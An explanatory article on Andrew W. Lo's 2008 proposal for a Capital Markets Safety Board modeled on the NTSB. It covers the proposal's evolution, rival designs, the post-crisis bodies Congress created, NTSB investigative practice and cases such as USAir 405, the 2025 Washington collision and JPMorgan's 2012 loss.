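# Andrew W. Lo's proposal for a safety board to investigate financial failures

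## Where the proposal came from and what became of it

In November 2008, Andrew W. Lo, a professor of finance at the MIT Sloan School of Management, proposed a US government agency called the Capital Markets Safety Board (CMSB), which Congress never created. He modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents and recommends safety changes but has no power to regulate. The CMSB's permanent staff of accountants, lawyers and financial engineers would have examined every failed financial institution, published a report on each failure and recommended ways to prevent similar ones.

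### The crisis and Lo's diagnosis

Lo made the proposal at a House committee hearing on hedge funds, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Hedge funds are private investment funds with few legal limits on what they buy or how much they borrow. Lo had studied them for years, and he disclosed that he also had a stake in them as chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex Group, a firm that managed several.

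Much of Lo's written testimony, *Hedge Funds, Systemic Risk, and the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008* (2008), concerns systemic risk, the risk that many financial institutions fail together, usually in a short time, and disrupt the whole financial system. The classic example is a banking panic, in which depositors all try to withdraw their money at once. An average of 2,000 US banks failed each year between 1930 and 1933, and Congress responded with deposit insurance, which nearly ended such panics.

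Lo thought the modern version worked through borrowing. An investor who buys securities with borrowed money pledges collateral to the lender. When the collateral loses value, the lender withdraws credit and the investor has to sell quickly, which pushes prices down further, especially for assets that few people trade. One fund can go through this without wider harm, but if many funds hold similar assets and owe money to the same few institutions, a small fall in prices can grow into a general crisis.

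Much of this activity had moved out of regulators' sight into the "shadow banking system", made up of hedge funds, investment banks, insurers and others that do some of what banks do but are outside bank regulation. Hedge funds' assets alone grew from $38 billion in 1990 to almost $1.9 trillion in 2007, according to industry figures that Lo reproduced. He and his co-authors had argued since 2004 that the funds were adding to systemic risk. But he warned the committee that the evidence was indirect, because the funds did not have to disclose what they held or whom they owed.

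Lo did not expect better rules to abolish crises. He asked the committee to imagine the chief risk officer of an investment bank in 2004 who is convinced that house prices will collapse. His superiors will not stop packaging mortgages into securities, because the business is profitable and their rivals are moving in. They will not halve the business either, because their best people would leave. If he bets the bank's money against the market, he loses money from 2004 to 2006 and is dismissed. Everyone acts in good faith, and the crisis still happens. Lo also drew on Charles Perrow's 1984 book on industrial disasters, which argues that accidents are normal in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between the parts and trouble in one passes directly to the next.

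Lo wanted inquiries into financial failures to look for causes, since looking only for a culprit would reveal little about some of them. He said the most pressing regulatory change was to give the public information about institutions that had "blown up." He thought officials had investigated past financial disasters badly. His example was the 1999 government report on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had nearly collapsed the year before. Several agencies wrote the report with none in charge, and the group's members had not worked together regularly on such inquiries.

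### From testimony to journal article, 2008–2011

The name Capital Markets Safety Board comes from Lo's testimony of 13 November 2008. Even then, he wanted the board to gather data from the shadow banking system and keep the public informed during a crisis, as well as investigate failures.

Eleven days later, Lo presented the idea to readers of the finance magazine Institutional Investor in *Learning from the Wreckage* (2008). This short version keeps the crash investigations and public reports but leaves out the data-gathering.

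In 2009 Lo revised the testimony for the first issue of the *Journal of Financial Economic Policy*, under the title *Regulatory reform in the wake of the financial crisis of 2007-2008*. He gave the CMSB three further mandates: to keep a historical record of financial blow-ups, to measure and monitor systemic risk, and to do research on it. He also now argued that the worst damage came from banks, insurers and money market funds that had taken hedge-fund-like risks without being ready for the losses. On that account, a board that studied only the shadow banking system would have missed much of what went wrong.

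Lo returned to the House in October 2009 with testimony titled *The Feasibility of Systemic Risk Measurement*. He now ranked measuring and monitoring systemic risk as his highest priority for reform, ahead of investigation. He proposed an independent agency modeled on the NTSB because systemic risk cuts across regulators with different aims. He assured them that the agency would work "in support of—not in competition with—all regulatory agencies".

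A few days later, on 3 November, he gave a keynote at a National Academies workshop in Washington. The summary of his talk in the National Research Council's *Technical Capabilities Necessary for Regulation of Systemic Financial Risk* (2010) lists 14 possible reforms, including an equivalent of the NTSB "or National Weather Service". Lo compiled the list from ideas then in circulation, and its inclusion does not mean that the Academies endorsed it. He also explained what he meant by systemic. On 14 April 2000 the US stock market lost $1.04 trillion, which was on the same scale as his estimate at the time of $1.5 trillion in losses from the crisis, yet nobody called it a systemic event. Shareholders know that prices can fall, but the losses in 2008 reached people who had not expected or prepared for them.

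The paper that later writers often cite for the proposal came last. Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010) circulated *The National Transportation Safety Board* as a working paper in October 2010, and the *Journal of Investment Management* published it in the first quarter of 2011. It is about the NTSB itself. In the published abstract, Fielding, Lo and Yang (2011) propose the agency as a model for managing systemic risk in "industries and contexts other than transportation", with financial services as one industry among many. Neither abstract mentions the CMSB, whose name and list of duties come from Lo's own work of 2008 and 2009.

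### Supporters and rival designs

Paul Architzel was one of the first to take up the idea, in Futures Industry Magazine in 2009. He was a lawyer who had spent more than 20 years at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets. He acknowledged that good inquiries had followed earlier disasters. The Brady Commission, for instance, reconstructed the 1987 stock market crash, and exchanges adopted many of its recommendations, including automatic trading halts. But he complained that each group of experts disbanded when it finished, and that what got studied depended on politics or private money. He doubted that NTSB-style forensics would suit financial disasters but still thought a permanent agency worthwhile. He also wanted the agency to have a power the NTSB lacks, to order financial regulators to act when a recommendation required several of them to cooperate.

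Thomas Stanton independently proposed a similar board in *Creating a Financial System Safety Board* (2009), a memorandum to the Treasury Secretary published in *The American Interest*. He notes that he learned of Lo's proposal just before the magazine went to press. He argues mainly that an agency with no rules to enforce is less prone to regulatory capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the firms they oversee. The board's five members would serve fixed terms, its budget would lie outside the yearly appropriations process, and regulators would have to answer its reports in writing.

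Stanton and Lo disagreed about what such a board should study. Stanton argued that banks often fail for reasons unrelated to the wider system, and that the ordinary regulators can deal with those cases. His board would look for dangers before they caused a collapse. He listed several it might have caught, such as the high leverage of the investment banks and the flawed ratings of mortgage securities. But he made the list after the crash, when it was much easier to tell which warnings had mattered. Lo's investigators would at least have started from a known failure, as the NTSB does.

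The economist Ross Levine (2010) argued in *The Governance of Financial Regulation* that regulators often knew about problems and did nothing, whereas Lo had argued that they were unprepared because they lacked information. In 1996 the Federal Reserve let banks hold less capital against loans if they bought credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. A bank with $10 billion of commercial loans could cut the capital it held against them from about $800 million to under $200 million. By Levine's account, Fed officials knew by 2004 of the growing problems in this market, and by 2006 of the fragility of the insurer AIG, a major seller of the swaps, but left the policy in place. If he is right, a board that only gave regulators better information would have changed little.

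Levine's remedy was a body he called the Sentinel. Its only power would be to demand information, and its only duty would be to judge financial regulation in public. It would mainly examine regulators. Lo's board could serve the same purpose if its reports were public and covered the regulators' mistakes as well as the banks'. Brandon Fuller of New York University read the 2011 paper this way, writing in *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* that NTSB reports help to "guard the guardians".

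Interest revived in May 2012, when JPMorgan Chase announced that it had lost at least $2 billion on a trading position. In MIT News' *3 Questions Andrew Lo on JP Morgan's multibillion-dollar trading loss*, Lo said that he could give three or four accounts of what had happened, and that the government owed the public a proper investigation before it wrote new rules. His MIT colleague Simon Johnson wanted the idea to cover near-misses as well. Johnson (2012) wrote that the public learns a great deal from bankruptcies such as Enron's and Lehman's, but that JPMorgan had survived, so no bankruptcy examiner would explain its loss. In a second column, *A Plan To Keep Wall Street From Blowing Everything Up Again*, Johnson (2012) considered who else might investigate. He wrote that the bank's regulators would have to expose their own oversights, and that the FBI would presumably look for crimes rather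 than for ways to make finance safer.

### What the government set up instead

By then Congress had created three bodies that overlapped with the CMSB. The first was the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up in 2009 to examine the causes of the crisis. Its report, published on 27 January 2011, was the closest the United States came to an accident report on 2008. A former staff member recalled in The American Interest's *Toolbox Constructive Dialogue* (2011) reviewing eight financial firms that failed to withstand the crisis and four that withstood it. The commission also made many of its interviews public, much as Lo had wanted his board to archive its cases. But it was temporary and examined only one crisis, and its conclusions, as Johnson noted, split along party lines. It left competing explanations of the crisis, whereas Lo admired the NTSB for ruling out rival explanations until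 one remained.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US law to follow the crisis, added two permanent bodies. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators to watch for systemic risk. It took on part of the monitoring Lo had in mind, but without the independence he wanted. Stanton had criticised the plan for such a council a year earlier, arguing that its members would avoid subjects that embarrassed their own agencies.

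The other permanent body, the Office of Financial Research, sits inside the Treasury and serves the council. On paper, it received most of the duties Lo proposed for the CMSB. Under the U.S. Code's *Organizational structure; responsibilities of primary programmatic units*, its Data Center collects data from regulators, commercial providers and financial firms. The Code also covers "position data", which identify the parties on the other side of a firm's trades. Lo's map of the financial network would require these data. A second unit, the Research and Analysis Center, measures and researches systemic risk. The Code also requires it to "investigate disruptions and failures in the financial markets" and make recommendations to the council.

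That last clause comes close to Lo's central idea, but it does not require the office to investigate every failure. It also directs the recommendations to a council of regulators, whereas Lo wanted a public report on each case. Congress gave none of the three bodies the job of briefing the public during a crisis.

After Dodd-Frank passed, the pension consultant Peter Arnold asked in Benefits Canada what had become of the CMSB and answered "nothing". He guessed that political finger-pointing and huge deficits had got in the way. In 2012 Johnson could find "no discernible effect" from the Office of Financial Research, which was then less than two years old.

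The Office of Financial Research has since become a productive monitor. In August 2026 it reported that hedge funds held about $2 trillion of US Treasury securities at the end of 2025, nearly three times as much as five years earlier. Lo could not obtain figures of this kind in 2008. The office has done less investigative work, and has done it more slowly. In September 2019 interest rates in the repo market, where firms borrow cash overnight against securities, jumped more than three percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target range. The office's researchers did not publish their explanation, that several events had coincided, until April 2023.

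Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in March 2023. The following month, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation each published a review of its own supervision of the banks. The Office of Financial Research's blog posts for the rest of that year covered subjects including repo lending, office property and digital assets, but none focused on why the two banks failed.

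## How the National Transportation Safety Board investigates without assigning blame

In their 2011 paper, Fielding and colleagues singled out several features of the NTSB besides its lack of regulatory authority. The agency had only about 400 full-time employees, but it could call on a much larger network of experts from other government agencies and private companies. It also let interested parties, often including the aircraft's manufacturer, join an investigation if they could give technical help.

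Because the NTSB has no regulatory authority, its investigators are free to criticize the regulator. The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. Congress moved the NTSB out of the department in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, an accident may expose mistakes in the department's rules or oversight, and an investigator inside the department could hardly be objective about them.

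The outside experts and the parties make up for the agency's small size. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees on 30 September 2025, down from 445 the year before, and it wants to return to that number. Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad. Few of them get a full investigation. In 2025 the board's members adopted 18 reports and left the other 1,418 to the staff. Even so, an agency of this size could not employ specialists in every model of aircraft, but each manufacturer already has specialists in its own. A manufacturer that takes part also learns early what went wrong and can start fixing it before the final report.

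### From the crash site to the recommendation

The NTSB sends a "Go Team" to a major accident. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002) sets out the procedure, though some details may have changed since. Specialists on call must be able to reach the airport within about two hours of hearing the news. An investigator from the regional office usually gets to the site first and takes charge until the team arrives. A full team covers 13 subjects, including weather, engines, maintenance records, air traffic control and human performance. Each specialist chairs a working group, and a senior official, the investigator-in-charge, runs the inquiry. Once the parties to the investigation have added their people, more than 100 specialists may be at work.

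Activity at the site stops for an opening meeting, where the investigator-in-charge decides who may take part in the investigation. The FAA is entitled by law to take part, but the NTSB can refuse the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The investigator-in-charge asks reporters, lawyers and anyone without useful technical knowledge to leave. Parties may send only their own employees, and each party's coordinator signs a statement accepting the rules. The FAA's representatives help with the investigation and judge whether the accident calls for immediate new rules. They may not use their role to collect evidence for punishing anyone.

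The groups then interview witnesses, go through maintenance records and examine the wreckage. If necessary, investigators reassemble the aircraft from its pieces. Each group keeps a single set of field notes, which every member must sign when the on-site work ends. A member who disagrees must write down what is wrong and why, and the NTSB treats silence as agreement. A manufacturer's engineer who thinks the group has misread a broken part therefore has to object while the evidence is fresh. Members answer to their group first and their employer second. They may not leave until the investigator-in-charge has approved the notes.

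Only the NTSB may release information about the investigation, and a party that does so without permission risks being expelled from it. The NTSB tries to hold two press conferences a day at the site. Its spokesperson gives documented facts and does not speculate about what they mean. Lo thought this practice reduced panic after a crash and wanted his financial board to do the same. He contrasted it with the inconsistent official messages of September and October 2008, which may have made the financial crisis worse.

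The team usually leaves the site within days, but the rest of the work can take a year or more. The staff test parts in the laboratory, write factual reports and open a public file of evidence. Sometimes they hold a public hearing with sworn testimony. The parties can submit their own views of the accident, but the NTSB's staff draft the report. The board, which has up to five members nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, then votes on the probable cause. It may list several causes and contributing factors.

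The board also votes on safety recommendations, each asking a particular recipient for a specific change. The recipient is free to refuse. The NTSB grades replies as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps a recommendation open until the recipient acts or the NTSB concludes that the recipient will not. In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 recommendations, closed 113 as acceptable and closed 12 as unacceptable. It had 1,143 open at the end of September 2025. When a danger cannot wait for the final report, the NTSB can issue an urgent recommendation during an investigation.

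### What makes the investigation blameless

A blameless investigation looks for causes to prevent a repetition, and leaves fault, liability and punishment to others. The NTSB can work this way partly because it has no regulatory power, so its investigators cannot fine an airline or suspend a pilot. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code also prohibits using any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident.

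Because of this rule, plaintiffs have to prove their case with evidence other than the board's report, so a mechanic who made a mistake has less reason to keep quiet about it. The parties also have less reason to fight over the wording of the probable cause. It is hard to establish whether witnesses are more candid as a result, because nobody can observe what they would otherwise have held back.

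The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) separates the board's report, which contains its conclusions, from the investigator's factual report. The ban covers the board's report, but the facts that investigators collected can still be used in court. Lawyers dispute what the ban excludes. In a case between Olympic Air and the Helicopter Technology Company, one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that the court nevertheless threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. A court can also order the release of more of a cockpit recording's transcript if a fair trial requires it.

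The ban applies only to suits for damages. It does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, an employer from dismissing a pilot, or the FAA from acting against the pilot's license on evidence it has gathered separately. The NTSB can also subpoena witnesses, so it does not depend entirely on voluntary cooperation.

The NTSB has a small role in punishment. It hears appeals from pilots, mechanics and mariners against penalties imposed by the FAA and the Coast Guard, and it received 284 aviation cases in 2025. Fielding and colleagues left this work out when they described the agency as "solely focused" on investigations and recommendations. The judges who hear these appeals work separately from the accident investigators, but a pilot who talks to the NTSB after a crash could later appear before it in a dispute over a license.

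### USAir Flight 405

Lo illustrated the method with the crash of USAir Flight 405 at LaGuardia Airport in New York on 22 March 1992. Workers had de-iced the jet before it left the gate, but traffic delayed its takeoff and ice formed on the wings again. The plane stalled just after leaving the ground, and 27 people died.

The board published its report, AAR-93/02, the following February. In the passage Lo quoted to Congress, the board gave two probable causes. The airline industry and the FAA had failed to give crews procedures suited to long delays in icy weather, and the crew had decided to take off without making sure the wings were clear of ice after 35 minutes of exposure. The board also cited, as a contributing factor, poor cockpit procedures and coordination that led the crew to raise the nose at too low a speed.

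Lo told the committee that the board had reached its conclusion "rather than placing blame on the technology, or on human error". He was right about the technology, but the board did name human errors, including two by the crew. It did not decide whether the pilots were at fault. Calling their decision a cause means that the plane would probably not have crashed if they had checked the wings or gone back for more fluid. To find them at fault, a court would also have to decide that they had fallen short of what anyone could reasonably expect.

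The board found that the industry and the FAA had not given the pilots adequate procedures, which counts in the pilots' favor. Quinn (2017) emphasized this in *When “SOP” Fails*, a case study of the crash. He argued that the aviation system had not fully identified the risks of icing or passed them on to crews, and that this led the pilots to believe they could take off safely.

Avoiding blame is difficult in practice. The board called the Flight 405 crew's procedures "inappropriate" and their coordination "inadequate", and most readers will take those words as blame. But the report imposed no penalty, and it identified a problem that other people could fix. Punishing the crew would not have taught other crews how long the de-icing fluid lasted. Airlines now spray planes just before takeoff in freezing rain or snow, a practice that Lo traces to the aftermath of the crash.

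### Conflicts of interest in the party system

The companies that help the NTSB find the cause of a crash are often the ones that victims' families will sue. Defenders of the party system think the parties keep one another honest. In a Salon article (1999), Norman Mineta, a former congressman who had overseen the NTSB as chairman of the House aviation subcommittee, said he could not recall a party ever being caught withholding information. He argued that every party wants to deflect blame but has to convince the others, who have their own reasons to resist.

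This works best when the parties' interests conflict and each can check what the others claim. An airline and a pilots' union may both want to show that a part failed, but neither is likely to know the part as well as its manufacturer. The FAA's position is also awkward because it takes part by law even when its own decisions may have contributed to the accident, as they did with Flight 405.

A year later, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) published *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the system by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. They concluded that the system worked well under most circumstances but that the conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. They also thought that poor training, equipment and facilities threatened the NTSB's ability to lead its own investigations. That weakness makes the conflicts more serious, because investigators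 who know less than the parties have to rely more on what the parties tell them. The study recommended a stronger party process, fuller statements of causation and better training.

The NTSB kept the party system. Its revised manual of 2002 includes the signed statements, the exclusion of lawyers and the rule that members answer first to their group, though some of these safeguards may predate the RAND study. In *INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), a law firm that sues over air crashes cited RAND and complained that manufacturers still steered investigators away from faults in their own products. The firm claimed that this was why the NTSB "virtually always" blamed pilot error.

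The firm has a stake in the matter, and its claim is too strong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The board found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective enforcement contributed. The case shows that the board can find against a powerful manufacturer, though it doesn't rule out subtler influence in other investigations.

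### Whether the board made flying safer

Fielding and colleagues wrote that the NTSB's recommendations had been "remarkably effective" in reducing deaths once regulators and industry adopted them. Vascik, Oye and McCray (2014) likewise concluded in *A Case Study of Planned Adaptation in Aviation* that the agency had helped reduce airline accidents and deaths by creating a rigorous process for updating safety standards.

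Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash.

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the NTSB. Engines, navigation, pilot training and cockpit warning systems all improved over the same decades, sometimes because of NTSB recommendations. The worldwide figure includes many countries where the NTSB has no authority, although its findings about American-built aircraft matter to airlines everywhere. There is also no period without investigations for comparison, because the Commerce Department was investigating air crashes from 1926 and the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1940,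 long before the NTSB existed.

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed, which is impressive for an agency that cannot compel anyone to act. But the figure excludes recommendations that are still open and doesn't measure how many lives the changes saved. Some recipients might also have made the changes anyway. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, conceded in the 2025 annual report that the agency's full impact can be difficult to quantify, because success means accidents that do not happen. Individual cases such as the de-icing rules are better evidence because one can trace a change in practice back to a finding and the crash that led to it.

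### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Within six weeks the NTSB had found that the helicopter route passed too close to the path of planes landing on one runway. It issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA on 7 March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

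The full investigation took a year and included a three-day public hearing. In January 2026 the board attributed the collision to systemic failures, and much of its finding concerned the regulator, the FAA. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route that nearly crossed the approach to the runway, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had failed to act on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also criticized the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. Congress had this kind of finding in mind when it separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation.

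The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. By September it had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). The NTSB uses that label when a recipient refuses a recommendation, acts too slowly or offers an alternative that the NTSB thinks would not work. The FAA said it had ordered controllers to keep helicopters and planes apart, had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing them in six more.

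The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Homendy said it could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. She complained that the NTSB had to recommend it "again and again and again" after each tragedy. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could do so without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers.

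The NTSB could only publish its objections and lobby Congress, which it did alongside some of the victims' families. The Senate had passed a bill unanimously in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House, where fast-track rules required a two-thirds majority. In April 2026 the House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10. Walsh reported on 18 November that the two chambers had agreed on the equipment but were still negotiating over military aircraft (*Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, 2026). On 7 December, more than 22 months after the collision, Senator Maria Cantwell announced a final agreement that included both chambers' armed services committees (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026).

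## How the financial board would work, and where the comparison with air crashes fails

Lo described the CMSB in about three pages of his 2008 testimony. He wanted it to investigate every failed financial institution, including small ones whose collapse hurt nobody else. He did not define failure, but referred both to institutions that had failed "in one sense or another" and to "every single financial disaster". It is therefore unclear whether the board would investigate a bank that lost billions of dollars on a trade but stayed open.

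Teams of forensic accountants, lawyers and financial engineers (who design and price complex securities) would stay together from case to case, so that they could spot what different failures had in common. They would keep an archive of their public reports.

Lo relied on investors to put pressure on firms by using the reports to avoid similar losses. Firms would eventually have to become safer to attract their money. For this to work, investors must be able to tell which firms share a weakness. Investors who read that heavy overnight borrowing caused a collapse can do little with that finding if other firms do not disclose how much they borrow overnight. Investors must also care about the weakness, and lenders to a large bank have less reason to care if they expect the government to rescue it.

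### Monitoring the system and informing the public

Lo also wanted the board to collect data on hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and the rest of the shadow banking system, and to combine this data with other regulators'. Elsewhere in the testimony, he said that any hedge fund whose positions had a total face value above $1 billion should regularly report its assets, borrowing, holdings, lenders and investors to regulators in confidence.

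The board would use such data to map the financial network. Suppose three hedge funds hold the same bonds and borrow from the same broker. Each fund may look safe when a regulator examines it alone. The map would show that a fall in the price of those bonds could cause all three to default on their loans from the broker at the same time.

This is monitoring, which goes well beyond investigating past failures. A monitor has to pick out the dangerous firms from thousands that still seem healthy, while an investigator works backward from a known failure.

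Monitoring was part of the idea from the start. Lo and Amir Khandani had used the board's name a year before the testimony, in a 2007 paper on quantitative hedge funds. According to Avery (2007), in *AI market round up*, a Euromoney item on alternative investments, they wanted a team that would monitor systemic risk as well as study every blow-up. One fund manager told the magazine that it was a great idea, "but the banks will never allow it".

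The NTSB offers little precedent for this work. For decades, as Fuller noted, it could not use airlines' routine flight data or voluntary incident reports. It gained access to information from such sources only through an agreement with the FAA, industry and labor groups. Combining the two jobs also creates a conflict of interest that Lo did not discuss. If the board's monitors missed a danger, its investigators would later have to examine their colleagues' mistake. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation to avoid a similar problem.

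Lo wanted a dedicated team of communications staff from several agencies, possibly based at the CMSB, to brief the public during a crisis. He did not blame the Treasury and the Federal Reserve for their inconsistent messages in 2008, because public relations had never been a significant part of their job.

### The case for a permanent board

Lo argued that the lack of a lead agency had added to the administrative work on the 1999 report on Long-Term Capital Management. A single permanent office could coordinate the agencies and keep the expertise for the next case. But Lo did not identify any errors in the report. His example shows that the process was awkward, but leaves open whether a permanent board would have reached better conclusions.

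Architzel gave more specific reasons in Futures Industry Magazine. One agency's findings may never reach the others, and agencies that study a problem together compete to protect their own missions. Private studies are hardest to organize after the most widespread failures, when firms have the least money and time to spare.

The inquiries into Silicon Valley Bank are better evidence for Lo's case. After the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office each published their own. The Fed later hired a consulting firm, Starling, for a fourth. In the Fed's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, officials said that staff had done the first review quickly and with a limited scope, and that the new one was "not about assigning blame".

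Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Starling's independence in a July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The firm had worked with Randal Quarles, who had led a loosening of bank rules as the Fed's vice chair for supervision. According to Warren, two of the earlier reviews had found that the looser rules contributed to the failure. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post and ordered the new review, had voted for the looser rules. Warren also cited a Politico report that the investigators had struggled to speak with former officials and obtain documents.

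Bowman announced the first findings in September. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners had thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong. Bowman said the looser rules had not caused the delay. The Fed did not release the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the first findings as an assessment of the conclusions of the three earlier reviews.

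A permanent board would not have needed a contract from the agency it was investigating, and Lo's design would have required it to publish its report. It might still be partisan, depending on who appointed its members. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, proposed a different safeguard in *How to Ensure That Independent Study of Regulatory Mistakes Leads to Near-Term, Meaningful Redress and Reform*. It would separate the inquiry into what went wrong from the work on reforms. The account of the failure would then be less likely to be biased toward a favored reform, but the people proposing changes would know the case less well. Lo's board would do both jobs, as the NTSB does.

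### Lo's claim about Lehman Brothers

Lo admitted the board would be expensive but thought the cost trivial compared with the losses it might prevent. He argued that a fully working CMSB "with the proper network map" could have forecast the impact of Lehman Brothers' collapse, and that the savings from that one case would have paid for the board for half a century.

He gave no figures, but a rough calculation supports this part of his argument. A board costing $200 million a year would cost $10 billion over 50 years, which is less than 1 percent of the $1.5 trillion in losses from the crisis that Lo estimated a year later. Preventing 1 percent of those losses would therefore have more than covered the board's cost.

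A forecast might not have prevented any of the damage from Lehman's default. To make one, the board would have needed reliable data on Lehman's debts and trading partners, including those abroad. Data on debts can show who would lose money directly if Lehman defaulted, but not whether customers of other institutions would panic. In his 2009 article, Lo attributed the most damaging effects of a crisis to panic among people who are unprepared for losses.

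Officials would also have needed to believe the forecast and to have the legal power and the will to act on it. Levine's account of the Fed's inaction over credit default swaps gives some reason to doubt that they would have acted. The costs of a rescue or an orderly closure would have reduced the savings.

Researchers could test the claim by reconstructing the map from records of August 2008, using a forecasting method they had fixed in advance. They would also need to apply the method to other failures, including some that did little wider harm, and count the false alarms, because a method that always predicted disaster would be useless to officials even though its forecast for Lehman was correct.

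Even a successful test would support only the monitoring part of the proposal. Congress has since given much of that monitoring to the Office of Financial Research. Lo's argument about Lehman does not depend on investigating past failures.

### JPMorgan's trading loss

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 is a better test of the investigative work, because Lo said at the time what he thought an inquiry should find out. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, had lost the money on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Lo told MIT News that nobody outside the bank yet knew whether the trades were a hedge against its other risks or a bet for profit. The answer mattered because regulators were writing the Volcker Rule, which would limit how far banks with insured deposits could bet for their own profit.

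As a simple test, Lo proposed that investigators ask whether the traders' bonuses depended on the group's profits or on how well it hedged. He thought the government could find out with a single phone call. He also guessed that the unit's senior managers had not received timely information about their risks.

The fullest official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets, but the traders bought more derivatives to offset the ones they had, and the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. As the portfolio lost value, the traders began pricing their holdings more favorably, hiding hundreds of millions of dollars of losses.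 The bank had lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of 2012.

JPMorgan maintained that the portfolio was a hedge but could not produce documents showing what it was supposed to hedge. The subcommittee also answered Lo's question about pay, finding, according to Bloomberg, that the way the bank paid the traders encouraged risk-taking and suggested a bet for profit. The distinction mattered because, according to The Nation's *A Failed Whale, and How to Fix It*, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had lobbied a senator to exempt "portfolio hedging" from the Volcker Rule and had implied that these trades would qualify.

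Lo's guess about the managers was less accurate. The traders' pricing did make the losses look smaller, but the subcommittee found that the office had also ignored repeated breaches of its risk limits. Better information alone would not have been enough if managers ignored the warnings they already had.

A board might not have uncovered many more facts. The subcommittee spent nine months on the case and collected nearly 90,000 documents, but the Levy Institute (2013) thought its report added little to JPMorgan's own published review except more detail on what the traders and their managers had said to one another. Four former London employees who had played key parts refused interviews, and the subcommittee could not subpoena them because they lived abroad. An American safety board would have had the same difficulty unless British authorities helped. Architzel had wanted his version of the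 agency to cooperate with foreign regulators.

The board would mainly have added independence, since JPMorgan had investigated itself and Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate inquiry, had helped write the provisions behind the Volcker Rule. A permanent board could also have compared the case with other trading losses and checked later whether banks had adopted its recommendations. But if Lo's board investigated only failed institutions, it would not have investigated this loss, because JPMorgan survived. Architzel's trigger, a loss above a set amount, would have covered it.

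### Whether a financial failure has a findable cause

In *Evaluating and Preventing a Massive Financial Crisis*, a PBS interview, Solman asked Lo whether the failure of an airplane part was an exact analogy for the financial crisis. Lo said it was, and argued that a Boeing 747 is complicated but the financial system is many times more so. Solman doubted that investigators would find anything like the frozen O-rings, the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Lo thought they would, but said the more important question was why NASA had failed when at least some of its engineers knew about the weakness.

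The comparison with the 747 does not help Lo's case much, because the cause of a failure is harder to find in a more complex system. His point about NASA is stronger, because investigators can establish from documents and interviews who knew of a danger and why nobody acted, whether the danger was a rubber seal or a bank's dependence on uninsured deposits. But a temporary presidential commission investigated Challenger, so the example does not show that such investigations need a permanent board.

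It is also hard to say where a financial failure begins and ends. Unlike a plane crash, which does not usually bring down other planes, a bank's collapse can ruin its lenders. A columnist in AeroSafety World (2009), a flight safety magazine, thought some features of the crisis were peculiar to finance. One was that sellers of credit default swaps had not recognized that many borrowers could default together in a bad economy. An inquiry into one seller would therefore soon extend to the whole credit market.

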